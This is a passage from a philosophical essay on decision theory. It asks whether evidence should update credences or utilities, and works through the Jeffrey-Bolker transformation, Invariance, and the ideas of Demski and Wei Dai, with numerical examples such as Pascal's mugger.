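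Suppose an agent gives Red and Blue even chances of winning an election, then glimpses a blurred screen of results and shifts to 0.8 for Red and 0.2 for Blue. Dividing the new credences by the old gives factors of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for Red and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for Blue. A friend offers a bet that gains 1 if Red wins and loses 10 if Blue does.

| What the agent updates | Weight on Red | Weight on Blue | Odds the agent acts on | Value of the bet |
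|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4:1 | −1.2 |
| Utilities only | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 4:1 | −1.2 |
| Both | 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 16:1 | 0.48 |

The agent who updates both takes a bet that is bad by its own credences.

The same thing happens on the noisy street, where the agent's credence that the stranger made an offer rises from 0.1 to 0.8, which multiplies the odds by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1. An agent who applies this factor twice acts on odds of 144:1, almost as if it had heard every word. In Bostrom's alley, if listening to the mugger doubled Pascal's credence to 1 in 10 quadrillion, updating either his credence or his utilities would make paying worth 99 happy days, and updating both would make it worth 199.

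The problem with such an agent goes beyond overconfidence, because the amount of overconfidence depends on how finely the agent describes the world. Suppose the blurred screen is replaced by a witness who names the true winner 80 percent of the time and now says "Red". If the agent's worlds specify what the witness says as well as who wins, the agent learns for certain that the witness said "Red", which had a prior probability of 0.5. Updating both credences and utilities then gives weights of 0.8 × 2 and 0.2 × 2, or 4:1. If the worlds specify only who wins, the agent has to treat the testimony as a shift from 50:50 to 80:20, and updating both gives 16:1 for the same testimony. Grain invariance rules out this sort of dependence on description, which is a good reason to count each piece of evidence only once.

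### Why choices cannot separate belief from value

The exchange between credences and utilities does not need any evidence to set it off. Take any agent with credences P and utilities U, and any other credence function Q that is above zero wherever P is. Multiply the utility of every outcome in state s by P(s) / Q(s). Then

Σ Q(s) × [U(A(s)) × P(s) / Q(s)] = Σ P(s) × U(A(s))

because the Qs cancel. An agent with credences Q and the adjusted utilities gives every act the value that the original agent gives it.

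After hearing the small offer, an ordinary agent has a credence of 0.01 that the stranger is genuine, while a trusting agent has a credence of 0.5. The trusting agent assigns a utility of −1 × 0.99 / 0.5 = −1.98 to losing the coin to a liar and 499 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 9.98 to paying a genuine mugger. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−1.98) + 0.5 × 9.98 = 4 to the trusting agent, the same as to the ordinary agent.

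We can use the friend's side bet, which costs 1 unit and returns 200 if the stranger is genuine, to tell a change of desire from a change of credence only if we assume that a unit from the friend is worth the same whether or not the stranger is honest. The ordinary agent values the bet at 1. If everything the trusting agent can win or lose is worth 1.98 times as much when the stranger is a liar and 0.02 times as much when he is genuine, the trusting agent also values the bet at 1, because 0.5 × (199 × 0.02) − 0.5 × (1 × 1.98) = 1.

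Watching the agents learn does not distinguish them either. If both conditionalize and agree on how likely each piece of evidence is in each state, new evidence multiplies their weights by the same factors, so they keep making the same choices.

Decision theorists call a utility function state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on the state in which the agent receives it. The standard way of reading credences from bets assumes that some prizes have the same value in every state. Several papers examine the problem this assumption creates, including Jean Baccelli's *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (2017). Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that when preferences seem to fix a unique probability function, it is unique only relative to a choice of which prizes count as constant in value, and that in some cases more than one choice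 is available.

Their example uses two currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next year, and an agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar only in the first case and receiving a dollar only in the second. If dollars have the same value to the agent in both cases, the agent thinks the two exchange rates equally likely. But the agent is then also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If yen have the same value in both cases, the agent must think the first rate twice as likely, with credences of 2/3 and 1/3. An observer who knows all the agent's preferences over such contracts still can't tell which credences the agent has without knowing which currency has constant value for the agent.

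Finance uses this freedom to price contracts. Suppose a slump and a boom are equally likely, and investors value an extra dollar twice as much in a slump. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays one dollar in a slump will cost 2/3 of a dollar, and one that pays a dollar in a boom will cost 1/3. Traders call these numbers risk-neutral probabilities, because they can price any contract by averaging its payments with these weights, as if nobody minded risk. A share that pays 60 in a slump and 120 in a boom costs (2/3) × 60 + (1/3) × 120 = 80, although its payment averages 90 by the real probabilities. The method moves the extra value of a dollar in a slump out of the utilities and into the probabilities. Those probabilities shouldn't be read as forecasts, since a slump and a boom are still equally likely.

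A theorist might try to rule out such transfers by restricting which outcomes can differ in value. Schwarz discusses a related complaint, from Lara Buchak and from Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin, that free redescription of outcomes would trivialize expected utility theory. He reports that in 1991 John Broome proposed a limit on redescription, under which two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

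Broome's limit handles some cases well. It is hard to think of a reason to care whether one eats an apple after a coin lands heads or after it lands tails, so the apple should have the same utility either way, and bets for apples reveal credences about the coin. But a dollar is more useful in a slump than in a boom, and some people would hate to lose a coin to a cheat. Broome's limit allows these differences in utility, so not every bet measures belief. The limit does help against the trusting agent, who needs some reason to value everything, including the friend's money, 99 times as much when the stranger is a liar. However, requiring such a reason goes beyond the formal theory that Vassend was discussing.

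### Why preferences divide into two parts

In his forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Wei Dai asks why human preferences should split into beliefs and values. Dai thinks the question matters because people treat beliefs as more objective than values. His example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what an idealized humanity would want. The AI would correct people's mistaken beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. One commenter objected that how preferences are represented is only a matter of interpretation and doesn't change behaviour. Dai replied that it does make a difference in Yudkowsky's proposal.

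The trusting agent and the ordinary agent choose alike until someone corrects their beliefs. Suppose the true chance that the stranger is genuine is 0.01. The ordinary agent's credence is already right, so it still pays. Correcting the trusting agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.01, while leaving its values alone, makes paying worth 0.01 × 9.98 − 0.99 × 1.98, or about −1.86, so it now refuses. Anyone who wants to correct an agent's beliefs but respect its values therefore has to distinguish the two, and the agent's past choices are not enough to do that.

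One of the two parts of Dai's question is why preferences have the structure of expected utility. Every standard derivation assumes some form of Independence, the principle that what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world does not depend on what happens in the others. If A and B are alternatives in one world, and C and D are alternatives in another, then an agent who prefers A and C to B and C must also prefer A and D to B and D. Without Independence, an agent could not value each world separately and then take a weighted average.

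In Dai's example, one transparent box holds an apple and another holds an orange. One opaque box holds an apple if a coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails, and a second opaque box holds the reverse. Independence forbids preferring both opaque boxes to both transparent ones, because those preferences conflict if the coin lands heads. Preferring the first opaque box to the transparent orange means preferring an apple to an orange in that case, and preferring the second opaque box to the transparent apple means preferring an orange to an apple. One commenter suggested that owning a Nintendo and a PlayStation is a problem for the principle, since each console is worth more with its own games. Dai replied that consoles and games belong to the same world, and Independence concerns what happens in different worlds.

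Dai thinks human preferences satisfy Independence at least approximately, and asks why. He sets aside uncertainty about one's own place in the world, where he thinks the principle fails. Yudkowsky had argued that people who violate Independence would become money pumps, paying again and again to end up where they started. Dai objects that this requires circular preferences, and that preferences can violate Independence without being circular. His objection seems right, but Hammond's argument about decision trees supports Independence without assuming circular preferences. That argument does assume that the agent has one rule of choice for every tree, which someone who doubts Independence might also reject.

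Dai also asks why people represent this structure as beliefs and values. He credits Vladimir Nesov with the observation that two probability functions can do the job of one probability function and one utility function. For example, if all the utilities are positive, multiplying the credence in each world by its utility and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives a second probability function. The desirability of any proposition is proportional to its second probability divided by its first. If two election results are equally likely, and the world is worth 3 under one and 1 under the other, their second probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. Dividing each by 1/2 gives 1.5 and 0.5, so the first result is three times as desirable as the second. Nesov also pointed out that one can mix the two functions until it is no longer clear which of them represents beliefs.

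Dai raises the possibility that the division is an accident of human evolution and not a feature of all rational minds, but does not claim that this is likely. Some commenters argued about a dog that is jabbed with a hot poker whenever it barks. One said that the dog comes to value barking less. Another said that it dislikes pain as much as ever and now expects barking to bring it. A further comment suggested that the jab simply weakens the connections in the brain that lead to barking, in which case there may be no fact about whether a belief or a value has changed. All three accounts fit the dog's silence, but seeing how it behaves in other situations, such as whether it barks once the poker is gone, would make some of them less natural than others.

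### Reasons for the usual division

The most obvious reason to update credences is that they are judged by how close they are to the truth. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argue in *Justifying conditionalization* (2006) that conditionalization maximizes expected epistemic utility, which measures how good credences are as credences. Pettigrew's truncated sum supports a similar argument, which he first gave with Hannes Leitgeb. The argument assumes that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value, and that any legitimate measure of accuracy is strictly proper, meaning that expected accuracy calculated with any coherent set of credences is higher for that set than for any other. It follows that conditionalizing gives the agent the credences with the highest truncated expected accuracy.

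The small offer gives a simple check. Let q be the agent's new credence that the stranger is genuine, and penalize it by its squared distance from the truth: q² if he is a liar and (1 − q)² if he is genuine. Weighted by the prior, and counting only the worlds with an offer, the expected penalty is

0.099 × q² + 0.001 × (1 − q)²

This is smallest at q = 0.01, the credence that conditionalization gives.

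Gallow objected that someone who cares only about accuracy has no evident reason to ignore accuracy in the worlds that the evidence rules out. His solution still counts every world, but changes the measure of accuracy when evidence arrives, so that every set of credences gets the same neutral score in the worlds ruled out. This applies utility conditionalization to epistemic utility. Pettigrew accepted this solution in a book but later changed his mind. He now argues that people who care about accuracy care how accurate they actually are, and that they learn from evidence which worlds are not actual. This seems the better explanation, because it does not require a person's standard of accuracy to change with every new fact.

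If accuracy matters, an agent who updates only its utilities has a clear fault. With the stranger standing there, it still has a credence of 0.9 that nobody has made an offer. Its choices are fine, but it would answer inaccurately if asked what had happened.

Vassend's other work complicates the appeal to truth but does not defeat it. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2019), he points out that scientists often study hypotheses they know to be false, so the probability they assign to a hypothesis cannot simply be the probability that it is true. In *On the Ecological and Internal Rationality of Bayesian Conditionalization and Other Belief Updating Strategies* (2026), he argues that in some common situations conditionalization is less rational than other ways of updating beliefs, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. These are reasons to doubt that all probabilities measure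 belief in a truth, or that conditionalization is always the best rule, but they do not justify an agent who has heard an offer in continuing to doubt that it was made.

A second advantage of the usual division is that people can share credences without sharing values. In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter suggested that evolution would have favoured a common prior, with differences between people confined as far as possible to their utilities. Someone who has learned a lot about a subject could then tell others the resulting credence without passing on all the evidence. If a traveller reports that 1 in 100 strangers who make such offers is genuine, that is useful to listeners however much they care about money. If the traveller reports only that losing a coin to a liar has utility −10 and paying a genuine mugger has utility 4,990, listeners can't tell how much these numbers depend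 on the traveller's love of money and how much on the rarity of genuine offers.

The usual division between credences and utilities also saves work when the same facts matter to many decisions. With 1,000 possible states and 10 kinds of prize whose values do not depend on the state, an agent needs 1,000 credences and 10 utilities. If evidence alters the value of each prize differently in each state, the agent may need up to 10,000 utilities. According to the same reply to Dai, an agent with two probability functions would have to update both, while an agent with a probability function and a utility function does half as much updating. One suggestion in another comment is that people separate out probability because it is the part of preference they know how to handle formally. They can feed a prior into an automatic tool and use their own judgement to weigh the results, even if they could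 never write down their utility function.

An agent who updates utilities could avoid most of these drawbacks by storing the old utilities and, separately, the factors by which to multiply them. But a prior multiplied by those factors is the posterior, so this agent would in effect have updated credences.

These advantages concern accuracy, communication and economy. None of them shows that someone who updated utilities would choose the wrong act, so an advocate of Vassend's position could accept them all and still say that the formal theory is neutral. The advocate has more trouble with attitudes that do not lead to choices. Suppose a passenger misses a train that later crashes. She knows that she was not on it, so her evidence rules out both the worlds where she boarded and died and the worlds where she boarded and arrived safely. Utility conditionalization assigns all of these worlds a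 utility of 0. Yet she is relieved that she missed the train, and would not be if it had arrived safely. She still thinks that dying in the crash would have been far worse than a safe journey. If the advocate replies that her relief comes from her old utility function, which she remembers and still endorses, then that function still records what she values, and the evidence has not changed it.

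## Desirabilities that move with belief

The best argument for fixed utilities applies to fully specified worlds, but no one ever gets to choose one. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, borrows an example from Leonard Savage, who treated a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome with a value of its own. But the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much anyone should want the swim depends on how likely they think these things are. Describing the swim in more detail would still leave some such questions open. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might still serve as outcomes, but he works with a theory that does not need them. Richard Jeffrey proposed this theory in *The Logic of Decision*, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms.

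### Jeffrey's theory

In Jeffrey's theory, the things an agent believes and the things an agent wants are all propositions. "I go swimming" is one, and so are "I get cramp" and "I pay the stranger". Every proposition the agent thinks possible has a credence P and a desirability V. If S₁, S₂ and so on form a partition, then

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

Desirability is still a weighted average, but of the desirabilities of more specific propositions rather than the utilities of worlds. In Bolker's version, a proposition can always be divided further, so no proposition is specific enough to describe a complete world.

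Savage suggested to Jeffrey that a proposition's desirability, V, measures how welcome the news of it would be. But welcome news is not always a reason to act. Broome discusses twins who think alike and must each be nice or nasty. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. For a twin who is 90 percent sure that the other will do the same, being nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and being nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet being nasty gives a twin more whatever the other does, so causal decision theorists conclude that V is a poor guide to choice. Broome replies that V is still a good measure of value, because a twin who found out that they were going to be nice would have reason to be pleased.

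The small offer shows how desirabilities move. Suppose the agent is sure to pay if anyone asks. There are then three worlds: nobody asks (credence 0.9, value 0), the agent pays a liar (credence 0.099, value −1), or the agent pays a genuine mugger (credence 0.001, value 499). The tautology is the proposition that is true in every world.

| Proposition | Desirability before the offer | Desirability after the offer |
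|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a liar | −1 | −1 |
| The agent pays a genuine mugger | 499 | 499 |
| No genuine mugger turns up | −0.099 | −1 |
| Somebody makes an offer | 4 | 4 |
| The tautology | 0.4 | 4 |

The agent's values for the single worlds stay the same. But "no genuine mugger turns up" gets ten times worse, because it used to mean a quiet evening in all likelihood and now means a liar. The tautology rises from 0.4 to 4, because the evening as a whole has become more promising. In each row, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of A together with the evidence E:

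V_E(A) = V(A and E)

This rule does not mention worlds, so someone who agrees with Bolker that there are no complete worlds can use it too. With it, defenders of the standard view can hold that evidence doesn't change values even if no proposition settles everything the agent cares about.

### Does learning that something is true change how desirable it is?

The desirability of "somebody makes an offer" was 4 before and after the agent heard the offer. This is an instance of what philosophers call Invariance, the claim that learning A does not change the desirability of A, or V_A(A) = V(A).

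David Lewis used Invariance in 1988 and 1996 to attack the idea that a rational person desires things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. In symbols, V(A) = P(Å), where Å is the proposition that A is good and V runs from 0 to 1. Lewis saw this idea as a rival to David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move us to act. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, think that many followers of Hume could accept it, because it concerns what rationality requires and not what beliefs and desires are. Someone who thinks that "good" just means "satisfies my desires" could accept it too.

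To illustrate Lewis's argument, suppose a man has credence 0.5 that an old friend will visit and credence 0.5 that a visit would be good, and treats the two propositions as independent. Someone he trusts then tells him that at least one of them is true. This rules out the case where both are false, which had credence 0.25, so his credence that a visit would be good rises to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. If desire matches belief about goodness, the visit now has a desirability of 2/3. But the news did not rule out any world where the friend comes, so his credence that the visit would be good, given that she comes, is still 1/2. When he learns that she is coming, the desirability of the visit must therefore drop from 2/3 to 1/2. Under invariance, it cannot change. The two assumptions conflict, and Lewis rejected the match between desire and belief.

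Lewis defends Invariance by appealing to complete worlds. A world that is specific in every relevant respect includes the truth about what is good, so we don't consult our own opinions about what is good when we value it. He says that a world where pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever would be good, though he has almost no credence that pain is good. If every world keeps its value, then A also keeps its value when one learns A, because conditionalizing on A preserves the relative credences of the worlds where A is true.

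Bradley and Stefánsson object that Invariance conflicts with the usual understanding of Jeffrey's own theory. Jeffrey set the desirability of the tautology at 0, since hearing that it will either rain or not rain is no news at all. By the averaging formula,

V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A) = V(tautology) = 0

As P(A) approaches 1, the second term vanishes, so V(A) must approach 0. Once the agent is certain of A, the desirability of A is 0, however good it seemed before. Suppose that surviving the day is 1,000 units better than dying. At a credence of 0.5 in survival, the news of surviving is worth 500 and the news of dying −500. At a credence of 0.999, they are worth 1 and −999. This fits how people react to news, since few people are thrilled to hear that they will live until tomorrow. Bradley and Stefánsson find the idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only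 what they do not already have.

They answer Lewis's defence of Invariance separately. For a world to include the truth about its own goodness, there must be a proposition whose content includes, along with everything else, that it would itself be good. They doubt that anyone has to accept that such propositions exist. One can instead pair each way the facts might be with each way the truth about goodness might be, which allows the proposition "it would be good if it rained" but not "it would be good if it were good that it rained". This blocks Lewis's argument for Invariance, but it gives no reason to think that the value of a pair changes when one learns something, so the case against Invariance still depends on the tautology.

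### Where to put zero

Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that both sides are right about different scales. One scale keeps the values of worlds fixed, and the other keeps the tautology at 0. Suppose two equally likely worlds have values 1 and −1, so the tautology has value 0, and the agent then learns that the second world is actual. That world is now the only possibility, so it must have the same value as the tautology. This value is −1 on the first scale and 0 on the second.

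In the small offer, keeping the tautology at 0 means subtracting 0.4 from every desirability before the offer and 4 from every desirability after it. "Somebody makes an offer" then falls from 3.6 to 0, paying a liar falls from −1.4 to −5, and paying a genuine mugger falls from 498.6 to 495. These numbers fall because the agent's evening has got better, so it measures everything from a higher starting point. The gap between the two payments is 500 both before and after the offer, so the agent has no new reason to do anything.

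Schwarz thinks it is a mistake to ask which scale is correct, and notes that Jeffrey made much the same point in 1977. He prefers to keep one scale. Bradley and Stefánsson also trace the failure of Invariance to the choice of zero, and say that the ranking of worlds need not change when beliefs do. Schwarz seems clearly right that a failure of Invariance is no evidence that learning changes what a person values.

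But resolving the dispute about zero does not defeat Lewis's argument. If desirability must equal the credence that something is good, then it is 0 for something certainly bad and 1 for something certainly good. A defender of that view can't move zero after each discovery, because credences have a fixed scale. If the values of worlds are also fixed, Invariance holds and Lewis's conclusion follows.

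Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple view anyway, for a different reason. Two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. We are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving her alone, so our credence that saving both would be good would have to be nearly 2, and no credence can be greater than 1. Broome's alternative allows many degrees of goodness. If Gᵢ says that the world is good to degree i, then

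V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Broome's formula is Jeffrey's averaging formula with the worlds sorted by value. Learning A cannot change P(Gᵢ | A), so the formula seems to imply Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting the worlds that belong to each Gᵢ change as the agent learns. With zero at the tautology, the world where the agent pays a genuine mugger is good to degree 498.6 before the offer and 495 after it. But this degree changes because the zero point moves, just as a town's distance from a traveller changes when the traveller moves. On Schwarz's fixed scale, no world's degree of goodness changes, so the puzzle does not arise.

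### Desirability under a supposition

Should the zero point of desirability move when one merely supposes that something is true? Let A and B be independent and worth $5 each. Schwarz points out that if B is already true, it seems reasonable to pay $5 for A, not $10. This suggests that the desirability of A given B is V(A and B) − V(B), the formula Bradley has long defended, which moves the zero to V(B). But someone who hears that both are true should be as happy as $10 would make them, which suggests V(A and B), with the zero left in place.

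James Joyce defended the second formula in his 2021 comments on Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. He argued that things an agent knows or supposes to be true can have a desirability other than 0, and that we need such values to explain how people choose. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) discusses Joyce's example of somebody who must choose between birdwatching and surfing without knowing whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Suppose the chance of binoculars is 0.6 whichever outing the person picks, and the values are as follows.

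| | Friend brings binoculars (0.6) | Friend brings a wetsuit (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatching | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Surfing | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

On Joyce's approach, the person supposes each outing in turn and asks how good things would be. Birdwatching scores 6.8 and surfing 3.2, so birdwatching is better. Bradley's formula would give both outings 0, because it resets zero for each supposition. It works well for measuring how much the right equipment matters on each outing. If the person is going birdwatching, the binoculars are worth 10 − 6.8 = 3.2 to them, and if they are going surfing, the wetsuit is worth 8 − 3.2 = 4.8, so the right equipment matters more for surfing.

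Bradley replies that we can choose without comparing values across suppositions. We compare, from our current standpoint, the desirability of the two situations we expect to bring about, and these are again 6.8 and 3.2. He accepts that Joyce's measure makes sense, but finds it odd to combine it with ordinary conditional credence. The credence in getting wet given rain does not depend on how likely rain was, so he thinks the desirability of getting wet given rain should not depend on how good rain is. This has some force as an argument about elegance, but it makes no difference to choosing an outing, since both philosophers use the same sums.

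### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Moving zero leaves the gaps between values as they were. Jeffrey's theory also permits a change that alters the gaps while leaving every preference between propositions the same. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, states both an existence theorem for such credences and desirabilities and a theorem about how far they are unique. With the tautology at 0, and apart from a change in the unit of desirability, the permitted changes are

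P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + 1)

V′(A) = V(A) / (cV(A) + 1)

where c is any number that makes cV(A) + 1 positive for every A. If c is positive, the agent has more credence in good propositions and less in bad ones, and the desirabilities change to compensate.

The transformation works because P′(A) × V′(A) = P(A) × V(A). Like credence, this product is additive across propositions that can't be true together, so the new credences are also additive and the new desirabilities obey the averaging formula. The tautology's credence stays at 1 because its desirability is 0. The order of preference stays the same because V / (cV + 1) rises whenever V rises.

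Take two equally likely worlds with desirabilities 1 and −1, and let c = 0.5.

| | Good world | Bad world | Tautology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Old desirability | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| New credence | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 |
| New desirability | 1 / 1.5 = 2/3 | −1 / 0.5 = −2 | 0 |

The new average is 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, as required. Both agents rank the only three possible propositions in the same order, with the good world first, the tautology second and the bad world last. But one agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely, while the other gives the good world a probability of 0.75 and the bad world a lower desirability than the first agent does.

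In the small offer, with the tautology at 0, a quiet evening has desirability −0.4, paying a liar −1.4 and paying a genuine mugger 498.6. If c = 0.5, the credence in a quiet evening falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the credence in paying a liar falls from 0.099 to about 0.03, while the credence in paying a genuine mugger rises from 0.001 to about 0.25. The desirability of paying a genuine mugger falls to just under 2. The same preferences therefore fit both a sceptic who would love to meet a generous magician and someone who thinks this is a real possibility but would be only mildly pleased.

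This exchange is more limited than the one in which a trusting agent can choose like an ordinary agent by valuing prizes differently in different states. The transformation multiplies the credences of equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so the odds between them never change. A proposition exactly as desirable as the tautology keeps its credence. For example, if the agent doesn't care how a coin lands, and the coin is unrelated to anything else, a credence of 0.5 in heads stays at 0.5.

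This agrees with how Bolker's axioms derive credences from preferences. Take two incompatible propositions A and B that are equally desirable, and a third, C, that is incompatible with both and more or less desirable than they are. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B are equally likely. Preferences can also rule out some credences when the propositions differ in value. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Bayesian Utility* shows that if three outcomes are equally likely and the agent prefers a to b, then it must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c". Suppose instead that a, b and c are worth 3, 2 and 0 and have credences 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Then "a or c" is worth 0.75 and "b or c" is worth about 1.33, so the agent prefers a to b but "b or c" to "a or c". An agent with these preferences cannot think the three outcomes equally likely, whatever its utilities. Nesov concludes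 that a prior is part of what an agent prefers. But an agent's preferences limit its prior, even where they do not determine it.

### Unbounded values fix the credences

The allowed values of c depend on how good and how bad things can get, because cV(A) + 1 must always be positive. If c is positive, this rule fails for any proposition with a desirability of −1/c or lower. If c is negative, it fails for any proposition with a desirability of −1/c or higher, where −1/c is now a positive number. So if desirability has no upper limit and no lower limit, c must be 0. Then P′ = P, and the agent's preferences determine its credences exactly. If desirability always stays between −M and M, c can be any number between −1/M and 1/M.

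If desirabilities are unbounded on only one side, preferences still don't fix credences and desirabilities. Suppose a version of Pascal can gain any number of happy days but can never be as much as 1,000 days worse off than the tautology. His credence that he pays and the mugger delivers is 10⁻¹⁶, and the desirability of this is 10¹⁸. With c = 0.001, the new credence is about 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 0.1 and the new desirability is about 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁵ = 1,000. No proposition has a new desirability above 1,000. The same preferences therefore fit either tiny credences with unlimited desirabilities or ordinary credences with desirabilities capped at 1,000. Broome concludes that an unbounded scale need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. This is awkward for anyone who wants to answer muggers by limiting utility, because in Jeffrey's theory one can sometimes impose the limit without changing any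 preference.

Theories that require preferences over more options are better at separating credence from value. The two agents in the table, for example, disagree about a gamble in which a fair coin decides between the good world and the bad one. The original agent values it at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and is indifferent between the gamble and the tautology. The transformed agent values it at 0.5 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 2 = −2/3 and prefers the tautology. Jeffrey deliberately left such gambles out of his theory. If the good world is one with fine weather tomorrow, the agent has to imagine a coin that controls the weather, and Broome reports that Jeffrey considered avoiding this the main advantage of his theory. Leaving these gambles out also lets the theory allow unbounded values. Theories that include every gamble have to rule unbounded values out, because otherwise one could construct a gamble with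 infinite expected utility, as in the St Petersburg paradox.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) defend Jeffrey's choice on similar grounds in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They want a theory for agents that are part of the physical world and can think about themselves, and they say it should not make an agent consider events it regards as impossible. That seems fair for a description of how an agent thinks. But people can say whether they would accept a coin toss to decide between two kinds of weather, even though nobody could arrange one, and we can learn something about their beliefs from their answers.

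### Demski on belief and value

The alignment researcher Abram Demski pictures the transformation geometrically, using an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. He represents each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal length is its credence and whose height is its credence multiplied by its desirability, so the slope is the desirability. If A and B can't both be true, the arrow for "A or B" is the arrow for A followed by the arrow for B. Tilting the whole picture, within limits, gives new credences and desirabilities without changing which arrows are steeper than others. Demski concludes that credence and value mean nothing apart from each other. He finds it natural to think of a credence as a measure of how much the agent cares what happens in a world.

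He also noticed that, oddly, a choice can become evidence about the world in the tilted picture when it wasn't before. Suppose a traveller at a fork in the road considers two possible worlds. In one, the left path leads to a golden city (1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). The traveller does not yet know which way they will go, and gives each of the four combinations a credence of 0.25. Going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. After the transformation with c = −0.5, the credence in the world with the golden city is still 1/2 overall, but it is 2/7 if the traveller goes left and 2/3 if they go right. The traveller still prefers to go left, because the city is now worth 2.

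Savage's theory excludes the second description from the start, because it requires states whose credences do not depend on what the agent does. Demski thinks this is cheating, but it will seem like common sense to anyone who thinks that a traveller's choice of path tells them nothing about where a city is. One of Demski's readers also objected that his conclusion depends on starting with preferences. E. T. Jaynes started with conditions on coherent belief, so he had probabilities before he said anything about utility. This is a good objection, because the transformation shows only that preferences among propositions do not always determine an agent's credences. That would imply that credences have no meaning of their own only if a credence were nothing more than its role in those preferences, but the traveller presumably has a view about whether the paths depend on their choice.

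### Expectations without a utility function

Demski also uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against the view that a rational agent must have a computable utility function over complete descriptions of the universe. On that view, an agent who cares about beauty would need a function that could find the beauty in a list of particles. Demski doubts that people have anything like this, though he finds it plausible that they have expectations about how good various events would be. In Jeffrey's theory, these expectations only have to satisfy the averaging formula and need not be derived from the values of worlds.

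His main example is a button that the agent may push on any day. Pushing it is worth 10 no matter when, and never pushing it is worth −10. To compute the utility of a complete history, a program would search for the day of the push, and if there were no push it would search forever. The expected utility may still be easy to compute. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/4 that it will push on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. The expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a push, the credence in ever pushing is 1/3 and the expected utility is −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. The agent can see that pushing now is worth 10, so it pushes.

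The main objection is that the expectation is computable only because Demski chose an easy prior. One critic proposed another, in which someone picks a computer program at random, runs it, and pushes the button if and when it halts. We can compute the chance of a push by any given day. But the chance that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute, so the agent can't compute its expected utility either. The critic also pointed out that a utility function could take descriptions of people and their lives as its input instead of particles. Demski accepted that he had not made much of a case against utility functions and had shown only an alternative that may be more useful. It may also be possible to recover utilities from desirabilities. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) start with a ranking of events by desirability and show that, if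 it meets certain axioms, a probability and a utility can represent it, and the consequences themselves can be derived from the ranking.

The button example is consistent with the standard view of learning, since the agent's expectation falls from 0 to −6 while the values of pushing and of never pushing stay at 10 and −10. Demski's preferred theory allows more kinds of change. It builds on logical induction, which treats credences as prices in a market of bettors, and it lets an agent revise its expectations of value in any way that does not make them too easy to exploit. Such an agent could come to value an event differently after thinking about it, without having observed anything, so the rule V_E(A) = V(A and E) would no longer describe every change. Demski compares this to reconciling an economist's picture of what matters with a hippie's, and sees no reason to assume that anyone ever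 finishes doing so.

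## Keeping both the prior and the utility function fixed

Demski's agent can change its mind about what is valuable just by thinking. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed an agent at the other extreme, which revises neither its credences nor its utilities, whatever it observes. This agent can still react to evidence because it chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. One policy for the walker is to take the umbrella if the forecast is bad and leave it at home otherwise. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then follows it. This approach is called updateless decision theory.

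In the small offer, the policy of paying if asked is worth 0.4 under the prior and refusing is worth 0, so the updateless agent pays, as does an agent who conditionalizes.

### Choosing a policy

Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He treats a possible world as a computer program and an agent as a procedure that such programs can run. When the agent receives an input, such as the sight of a stranger with his hand out, it works out how each program would run under each output the procedure could give for that input. It then gives the output with the highest expected utility. If a world contains two copies of the agent, or somebody who predicts the agent by simulating it, the output affects that world in several places, and the agent takes all of them into account.

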